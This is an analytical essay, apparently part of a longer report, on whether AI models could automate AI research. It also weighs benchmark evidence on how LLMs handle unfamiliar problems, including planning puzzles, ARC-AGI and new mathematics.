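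Someone who expects a new method can't simply adopt the revised date of 2030, because the threefold annual improvement in algorithms comes from research on deep learning, and much of it may not carry over to a very different method. Cheaper hardware helps almost any method, but hardware prices fall more slowly than algorithms improve. At the rate implied by the commenter's prices, the cost of a lifetime-scale run falls by about a third each year, or tenfold every six years.

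## The case that limited models could automate AI research

Cheap hardware lets researchers test more ideas, but someone still has to write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. If LLMs can do most of that work, they could speed up AI research before they are general, and that research could then supply whatever they lack. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski argues that LLMs may keep basic limitations compared with people and still be good enough to do much of the work of removing those limitations. They would only have to keep improving at the skills that matter for AI research, and their other skills could catch up later. Developers can also retry after a failure, so they don't need to know in advance everything that is missing.

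Benson-Tilsen says many short-timeline forecasts rely on a hidden assumption, that current designs aren't very creative but don't need to be for human researchers to reach creative AI within a couple of years. He wants people who believe this to say so and defend it.

### The stages in AI 2027

The best-known defence is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland give the reasoning behind the scenario's second half. They divide the path to superintelligence into four stages. For each stage, they estimate how much faster algorithms would improve than if people worked alone, and how long people alone would need to reach the next stage. Both estimates hold training compute fixed.

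| Stage | What the system can do | Speed-up | Time to next stage, people alone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, better than the best engineer | 5× | 4 years (15% chance of none) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, as well as the best researcher | 25× | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than anyone | 250× | 95 years | November 2027 |
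| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000× | – | April 2028 |

The dates are close together because each stage speeds up the work on the next. At about 11 times the normal speed, roughly midway between 5 and 25 on a logarithmic scale, research that would take humans four years takes about four months. But the 80 percent interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

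The sequence also starts from an assumed date. The scenario team considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a revised forecast, pushed back the full automation of coding by three to five years. A significant reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

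The stages need very different amounts of generality. A superhuman coder has to do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and 5 percent of the company's computing power has to be enough to run 30 copies for every researcher, but the coder doesn't need good ideas. In the scenario, OpenBrain's early 2026 model makes algorithms improve 50 percent faster even though it is bad at video games it hasn't played before, which Chollet would count as a serious lack of generality.

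A superhuman AI researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. To do this, it must come up with original ideas in at least one field, so if Benson-Tilsen is right about LLMs, progress would stop short of this stage unless people found the missing ideas. The final stage covers every cognitive task, so it needs full generality. Proponents of the argument hope that the earlier systems will help to build the later ones, so that generality isn't needed until later. In March 2027 of the scenario, thousands of automated researchers invent a better form of memory and a more efficient way to learn from solved problems. By October, the gap in learning efficiency between AI and people is shrinking fast.

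### Coding is easier to grade than research

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but nobody can quickly check whether a research project was worth doing. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore expect AI to learn to implement experiments before it learns to choose them. In the scenario, "research taste" (judgment about what to try and what to conclude from the results) is hard to train because feedback takes longer and there is less data.

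The difference isn't absolute, because some questions about research have checkable answers. Developers could ask a model to predict an experiment's result before they run it, or train a model on data that stops six months ago and ask which research directions have turned out best since. But making good predictions about other people's experiments may not require the ability to think of new experiments.

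Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, and a 55 percent chance that it only needs new training environments, some of them expensive to run. They give the remaining 30 percent to cases in which the gap is a scientific problem, for instance because research requires learning from little data and current methods can't do that. They guess that people alone would need about 5 years to solve it, with a range of 2 to 15.

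This last case is closest to what sceptics believe, and the guess of 5 years matters more than the 30 percent. A superhuman coder that speeds up research fivefold would finish in one year what would take people alone 5, but would still need 10 years for what would take them 50. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose "years, but not decades" by looking at how many similar barriers the field overcame in the previous decade. Benson-Tilsen would object that those were presumably the easier ones.

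Some studies have measured AI models' research taste. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison by Anthropic of decisions that Claude and human researchers made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models released in 2025. If the comparison was fair, it is evidence against the claim that models can't learn to choose well. But choosing the next step in a project that someone else started is easier than thinking of the project. The paper also cites a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly, and another in which AI systems that attempted whole projects were weak at both taste and execution.

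### Why much faster coding gives only a modest speed-up

Speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. If coding takes up a share f of research time and AI makes it k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

Under Amdahl's law, the time taken by the rest of the work limits how much faster coding can make research. If coding takes half the time and becomes 100 times faster, research becomes only about twice as fast. For the same improvement in coding to make research five times as fast, coding would have to take up 81 percent of the time.

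Kokotajlo and Lifland expect roughly a hundredfold speed-up in coding, but they reach their factor of 5 by assuming that the company would reorganise its research. With code available almost immediately, the company could give nearly all its computing power to its best project for a while instead of dividing it among teams (a factor of 1.5 to 3). It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2), and learn more from each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). They lower the estimate slightly because copies of one model share the same blind spots. The result is about 5.8, which they round down to 5.

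These are guesses, and multiplying them may exaggerate the total. An extended version of the calculation gave a factor of 417 for the superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and used surveys to lower it to 25. They had no comparable survey for the coder, so its factor of 5 may also be too high.

A reply in the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* points out that the definition of each stage covers even the skill AI is weakest at. A superhuman coder, for example, must beat human engineers at every coding task, including the one that would otherwise hold up the rest. This makes the speed-up at each stage more believable but the dates less believable, since a stage begins only once the slowest skill to develop has reached the required level.

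The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the new constraint at Anthropic, because people there can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Computing power for experiments is another limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess from small, informal surveys that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would progress 40 percent as fast. By extrapolation, if every researcher worked 30 times faster with the same computers, research would become only about 7 times faster. The limit would be less severe for a method that needs no more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, since its experiments would need little computing power. The argument from cheap hardware and the argument from automated research therefore support each other. Automated coders would be most useful for small, unusual experiments that hardly anyone has had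 time to try.

### Time horizons

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, another part of the AI 2027 research, estimates the date of the first stage partly by extending METR's time-horizon trend. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then tests models on the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The model itself may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

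GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes in 2023. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because a model that succeeds at nearly every task in the set may have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and METR can't tell which without enough longer tasks.

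A 50 percent success rate is also low for unsupervised work. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of a task, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 5 hours, and completes a month-long task of 160 hours about once in a thousand attempts. Anthropic estimates that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to 160 in a little over a year, but METR would need new tasks to confirm that growth.

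METR's tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, so they measure the ability needed for the first stage of AI 2027 and provide much less evidence about the second. Anthropic also cites a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Success on it rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. This test has the same limitation, because reproducing a result requires careful engineering but not choosing the research question.

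### What "leads" means

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from Epoch and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL3, AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5, where the AI would also identify the problem.

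IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks, which it drew from its internal records and Slack messages in July 2026 and sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Because the ratings came from Anthropic's own model, they may reflect the optimism of the company's staff about Claude, and no outsider has checked them.

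A rise from 1 to 26 percent also doesn't mean that research became 26 times more automated. A task counts towards the figure as soon as it moves from AL3 to AL4, so many small improvements could move a large group of tasks to AL4 within a few months. The figure doesn't measure speed either. If those tasks had taken 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, research would be about 35 percent faster by Amdahl's law. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise.

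OpenAI made a similar claim the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. Such a system could save researchers a lot of time, but it can't replace them while people still have to choose and define the tasks.

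Both companies judged their own systems. Outsiders could run a stronger test by giving an AI system the questions behind unpublished papers, whose answers it couldn't have learned in training, and asking the researchers who wrote the papers to judge its work. If they praised the engineering but rejected the research, both sides could explain the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland would expect it from a system approaching their first stage, and Benson-Tilsen would expect it from a system that will never reach their second. If the researchers accepted the research, Benson-Tilsen would find that harder to explain, unless most of the work had gone into choosing the question.

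### Whether the loop sustains itself

Even if AI speeds up research, progress may not keep accelerating. Each improvement makes the next models better at research, but the remaining improvements also become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. For this to happen, three quantities must multiply to more than 1:

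r × e × c > 1.

The first, r, is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The last, c, is how much gains in algorithmic efficiency raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate c at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The remaining quantity, e, is how much one more ECI point raises research productivity. It would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

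Nobody has measured e directly. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Even if that is right, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. A 15 percent gain per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

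Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. People find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. But METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

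The conclusion that the loop falls short is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a newer estimate of ten times a year, which covers every part of training. With the newer estimate and the same threefold growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

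A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress. If r is 1 and productivity rises 9 percent per point, the product is about 0.56. If those values stay fixed and outside inputs grow steadily, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would from those inputs alone, since 1 / (1 − 0.56) is about 2.3. If AI has only doubled productivity over the same 16 points, the factor is about 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues expect e to rise, because the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

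There is little sign yet of a dramatic change in the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own rate of progress. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This evidence fits a modest speed-up better than the fivefold one that AI 2027 assigns to its first stage, but it doesn't refute the scenario, because that stage hasn't arrived by the scenario's own definitions.

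### Faster progress at the wrong thing

Faster AI research may not make AI more general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only the narrow abilities, so AI could become extraordinarily good at optimising code and solving mathematics problems while improving slowly at work that is hard to grade.

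The loop could also stall if AI speeds up only part of the research. Suppose training needs two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improved that process until it needed no computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt". If AI can improve engineering but not the underlying ideas, it can produce at most a growth spurt by itself.

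Progress might still spread from the narrow abilities to the broad ones. While trying to raise benchmark scores, a system could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples or keeps learning while in use. AI 2027 describes essentially this scenario. But such an algorithm might at first do little to improve scores on existing benchmarks, in which case optimising for those scores would not favour it.

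### LLMs as an ordinary research tool

Byrnes doesn't expect LLMs to discover the new method that he thinks AGI needs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he grants that they will probably help researchers, but only in the way that earlier tools have, such as PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks), arXiv (a site where researchers share papers) and Google. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some experts at a July 2025 workshop thought that automation could dramatically accelerate AI research, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software.

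Byrnes's comparison is useful for judging forecasts based on past progress. Researchers made that progress with steadily improving tools, so a forecaster who extrapolates from it already assumes that tools will keep improving. LLMs should shorten the forecast only to the extent that they help more than a typical new tool.

They plausibly do, since a search engine can't write and run an experiment. Even a partial speed-up would shorten the search. If LLMs doubled the pace, ten years of research would achieve as much as twenty did before. By Alexander's version of Lindy's law, the chance of an advance as big as the transformer within ten years would rise from 53 to 69 percent, and of one as big as deep learning from 38 to 56 percent. Benson-Tilsen, who doubts that AI will more than double the pace, could accept this. His view would still be far from Demski's, because a search that would have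 taken sixty years would still take thirty.

The doubling would also have to apply to the right research. AI companies mostly use their automated researchers to improve LLMs, and coding agents that excel at familiar deep learning software may be less useful for developing a brain-like algorithm. If finding the right idea takes most of the search time, Amdahl's law limits the benefit of automating the rest. For example, if implementation took a fifth of the time, LLMs that did all of it would speed up the search by at most 25 percent.

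### The generality this argument still needs

Anthropic distinguishes a future in which people keep choosing the direction from one in which AI fully improves itself. The two futures need different amounts of generality. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic thinks it is on the first path and imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more.

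If people supply the ideas, the models mainly have to be reliable over long tasks and write code for methods that barely appear in their training data. They also have to detect surprising results. GPT-6 Astra often failed to do this in the simulated rooms with altered physics, where it usually stopped at an incomplete explanation. A person can make up for that by checking the results, though this uses up some of the time saved. This version of the argument is most convincing to someone who agrees with Demski that the field has plenty of good ideas and too few people to test them.

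To automate the research itself, models must also come up with good ideas in machine learning. This still requires far less than full generality, since they would not need to write novels or run a business. But it does require the ability that Benson-Tilsen and Chollet think LLMs lack. A forecast of superintelligence within a year of the first superhuman coder assumes that models will acquire this ability almost immediately.

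## Evidence from problems the models have not seen before

An LLM that passes a hard exam may have worked out the answers, or it may have been trained on very similar questions. Most benchmarks can't distinguish the two. To find problems on which memory should help very little, researchers have disguised familiar puzzles, invented new ones and turned to unsolved mathematics problems. If LLMs mostly retrieve stored solutions, as Chollet argues, they should do much worse on these problems than on ordinary exams.

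### Blocksworld and its disguises

A Blocksworld problem begins with a few coloured blocks, some on a table and some stacked on others. The solver must list the moves that lead to a required arrangement, moving one block at a time and only when nothing is on top of it. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35 percent of them, and people did substantially better.

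The researchers then renamed everything in the same problems to make "Mystery Blocksworld". *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists the substitutions. Picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking one becomes "feast", and an object that sits on another object "craves" it. The rules stay the same, so both versions are equally easy for a conventional planning program. A model that reasons from the rules should also manage the disguised version, perhaps with more effort, but one that relies on having read a great deal about stacking blocks can no longer use most of what it read.

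GPT-4 solved 1 of the 600 disguised problems without an example, 26 with one, and 54 with one that explained every step. With random strings in place of words, it solved none without an example and 12 with one. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a model given extra training on planning problems that solved none of the disguised ones. Its answers tended to use moves from ordinary Blocksworld instead of following the new rules. This result is very close to what Chollet's account predicts.

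In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax objects that the disguise was unnecessarily hard because it conflicts with the ordinary meanings of English words. People would also struggle with a page of random strings. The difficulty of the disguise probably explains part of the drop, but *LLMs Still Can’t Plan; Can LRMs?* reports that GPT-4 reached only 10 percent even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised terms back.

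OpenAI's o1-preview did far better in September 2024. It solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems, 52.8 percent of the disguised ones and 37.3 percent of a version with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar gap in another planning domain, where the scores were 94 percent on the plain version and 52 percent on the disguised one.

o1-preview was still fragile. It solved only 24 percent of 110 undisguised problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 moves. A small, constant chance of error on each move can't explain the drop from 97.8 percent on the short problems. If those took about eight moves on average, the same error rate would still give about 90 percent success on plans of 40 moves. A cap on how much the model could write before answering may have contributed, since its reasoning stopped getting longer on the harder problems. When the researchers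 made the goal impossible, the model recognised this in 27 percent of cases and produced a full plan anyway in 54 percent.

Later models have mostly closed the gap. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight planning domains, so no model could have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks. For the disguised version, they replaced all the names with random strings.

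| Solver | Problems | Plain, solved | Disguised, solved | Disguised as a share of plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small Blocksworld | 210 | 1 | 0.5% |
| o1-preview | 600 small Blocksworld | 587 | 317 | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 new, eight domains | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 new, eight domains | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 360 new, eight domains | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 new, eight domains | 245 | 231 | 94% |
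| Best planning program | 360 new, eight domains | 234 | 234 | 100% |

The disguise may not have fully worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, but never the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, dropping from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success had depended on recognising the domains, the drop should have been larger in the ones it didn't recognise.

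This is strong evidence that the best models no longer depend on familiar wording. It's weaker evidence about how they handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, because all eight domains come from a well-known planning competition. Gemini also needed far more written reasoning for the disguised problems, while the planning programs ran on a single processor core. Not every recent model has reached this level. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Flash, without help, solved about 97 percent of an older set that included Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse on the same set unless it used the paper's planning method.

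### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers tested models on longer versions of four familiar puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

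The models included DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They solved small puzzles but almost never solved larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at around eight disks. As puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle did not meaningfully improve their results.

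A comparison between two puzzles gives more direct evidence about whether the models rely on memory. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. In the river-crossing puzzle, three actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had probably seen fewer solutions to this puzzle because the web has fewer examples of it beyond the smallest sizes.

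Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointing out that Apple had included impossible river crossings, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and had counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen also argued that models stop early on the Tower of Hanoi because the full list of moves is too long. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution, several models succeeded with 15 disks, though he ran only a few trials.

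Including the impossible puzzles was clearly a mistake, and Apple's revised paper omits them. It also notes that most of the models had already failed on the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved. The argument about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room for at least 12 disks, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. The 15-disk program is also weak evidence, because the models have certainly seen this standard programming exercise many times.

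Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time to keep the answers short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. It easily solved river crossings with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. The hard cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. This suggests that the models had trouble searching for a solution when few exist. The Tower of Hanoi needs no search if the solver follows the usual rule, which could explain why Claude managed 31 moves of that puzzle but not 11 of the river crossing.

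The sudden failure on the Tower of Hanoi may simply be due to errors accumulating as the number of moves grows. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time would solve the puzzle in 53 percent of attempts with six disks, 28 percent with seven, 8 percent with eight and less than 1 percent with nine. This looks like a collapse, although the error rate per move stays the same. It would also explain why the algorithm didn't help, since the model would already know what to do but would make occasional mistakes in carrying it out.

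Real errors are less regular. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models that don't reason before answering make more mistakes when the conversation already contains their own errors, and that removing the earlier turns helps. In one example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B played the seven-disk puzzle correctly for 22 moves, made an illegal move, and announced that it had finished after move 63, although the solution takes 127. A careful person might also make a mistake, but would probably notice that the disks were in the wrong place.

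The Tower of Hanoi is one of the best-known puzzles in computer science, so failing it is evidence that the models are unreliable, not that they can't handle anything new. Apple's results give more reason to doubt that these models can complete long tasks than to doubt that they can reason in unfamiliar situations.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 so that every task would have its own rule. As in ARC-AGI-2, the test taker works out the rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells wide. A simple rule might be to fill every closed outline in the first grid with yellow to produce the second. The tasks need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. People take about 30 seconds per task on average.

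The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20 percent until 2024. That year's best contest entries reached about 55 percent, and the breakthrough was to keep training a network on each task's examples before it answered. Reasoning models then scored higher still. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think passed 85 percent, the original target for the grand prize, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.

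*ARC-AGI-3* adds that LLMs without a reasoning stage still did poorly on this first test as of March 2026. That supports Chollet's criticism of models that only predict text, but it also means his criticism doesn't apply to LLMs that reason before they answer.

ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark released in 2025, has tasks that combine several rules. The winner of that year's contest scored 24 percent with a small network and limited computing power. Larger commercial models later scored much higher.

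Both tests have become worse measures of how well models handle new problems. The hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, so a company can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of tasks, leaving few hidden tasks that look new to the model. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, believes something like this has happened, whether or not the companies intended it. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff saw the model refer to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC files use these colour codes, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours.

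Correct answers also have limits as evidence. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) notes that both tests score only the final grid. Dhar and colleagues found that models' ARC scores match poorly with users' preferences and with performance on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. This is a reason not to treat the score as a general measure of ability, but it doesn't discredit ARC as a test of how models handle new problems, since most practical tasks are familiar.

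ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most a few keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided anything that resembled an existing game. They also compared the new games with each other and considered two too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs.

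The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

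The best models scored below 1 percent when the test came out. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent. GPT-6 Astra was released in September and received two very different scores.

### Two scores on the same day

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness (the software that connects the model to the game) and 99.9 percent with another. The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember.

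OpenAI had complained in July about the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could still see its earlier moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

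ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, lets models use these memory features. The table gives Astra's scores at four of the six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with its memory intact and no extra reasoning than without that memory at the maximum reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this as evidence that the harness mattered more than the reasoning. It also corrects a comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent that was widely repeated, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol got its score with the standard harness, so it is fairer to compare it with Astra's 62.7 percent.

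The memory features contain no information about the games, however, so Astra still had to work out each game's rules and goal. It is misleading to say that the harness solved the games. With the adapter, Astra at maximum reasoning used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions. Astra can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar game from less experience than most people need.

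ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness, which supplies all the information needed and leaves the model to decide what to write down. This is reasonable, because someone learning an unfamiliar job has to judge which observations will matter later. Astra's notes evidently left out things it needed, so the lower score is more relevant to what the model can do alone. But a company that wants to use Astra will give it the better memory, which makes the higher score more relevant to what AI can do in the economy.

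Some harnesses contribute more than memory. Strands Agents says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with its own harness. If this is right, and the harness contains nothing specific to these games, Opus 5 already had most of the necessary ability, and the standard scores exaggerate how much better Astra is. But the more a harness's developers know about the test, the less credit the model deserves. A model deserves more credit when it builds its own tools, as Astra did in a separate trial where ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols.

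ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a player who has misunderstood something will usually get stuck. In the simulated rooms with altered physics, Astra had no such signal and usually settled for an incomplete explanation. It seems to be very good at working out an unfamiliar system when it can see whether it has succeeded, and much worse when it has to notice for itself that something remains unexplained.

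### New mathematics

Mathematicians can often confirm that a problem is unsolved, so a correct solution can't simply be a copy. FrontierMath Tier 4 offers slightly weaker assurance, because the people who wrote its research-level problems know the answers. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 percent when Epoch released the problems in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and had by then replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. But the corrections can't plausibly explain a rise from about 5 percent to nearly 100.

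Models have also worked on problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old question about networks. On 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts by a model that is not yet public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

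A Lean proof is excellent evidence that a formal statement is true. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, that the result is new and that it matters. Checking hundreds of manuscripts will take much longer than a day. The number of papers is also a poor measure of the model's reliability, because that depends on how many problems it attempted.

If even a modest fraction of these results are correct, it will be hard to argue that LLMs only retrieve solutions, unless "retrieve" includes combining known methods into proofs that experts had failed to find. The results would not necessarily meet Benson-Tilsen's demand for interesting new concepts, because a model can prove a human conjecture using only concepts that people invented. But hard proofs sometimes require new concepts, so some of the manuscripts may contain them. If mathematicians adopted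 a definition from one of these papers and used it for something else, that would be a good sign that it was an interesting new concept.

Mathematics also suits current methods unusually well, because its literature is enormous and a computer can check a formal proof. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that broad knowledge of a field and an exact way to check answers determine where reasoning models can automate work. On that view, we can infer little from the results in mathematics about research in which nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

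### What counts as new

As eggsyntax pointed out, nobody has a good account of what counts as new for an LLM, which is a problem for all of these tests. A test can be new to its designers and still resemble something in the training data, and only the company that trained the model could check.

Researchers can reduce the chance that a model is remembering answers by testing it on a new exam. Shojaee and colleagues compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam, which suggests it was easier, but the models did worse, probably because the 2024 questions had leaked into their training data. Corrêa and colleagues went further by generating new problems and removing the familiar names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did well.

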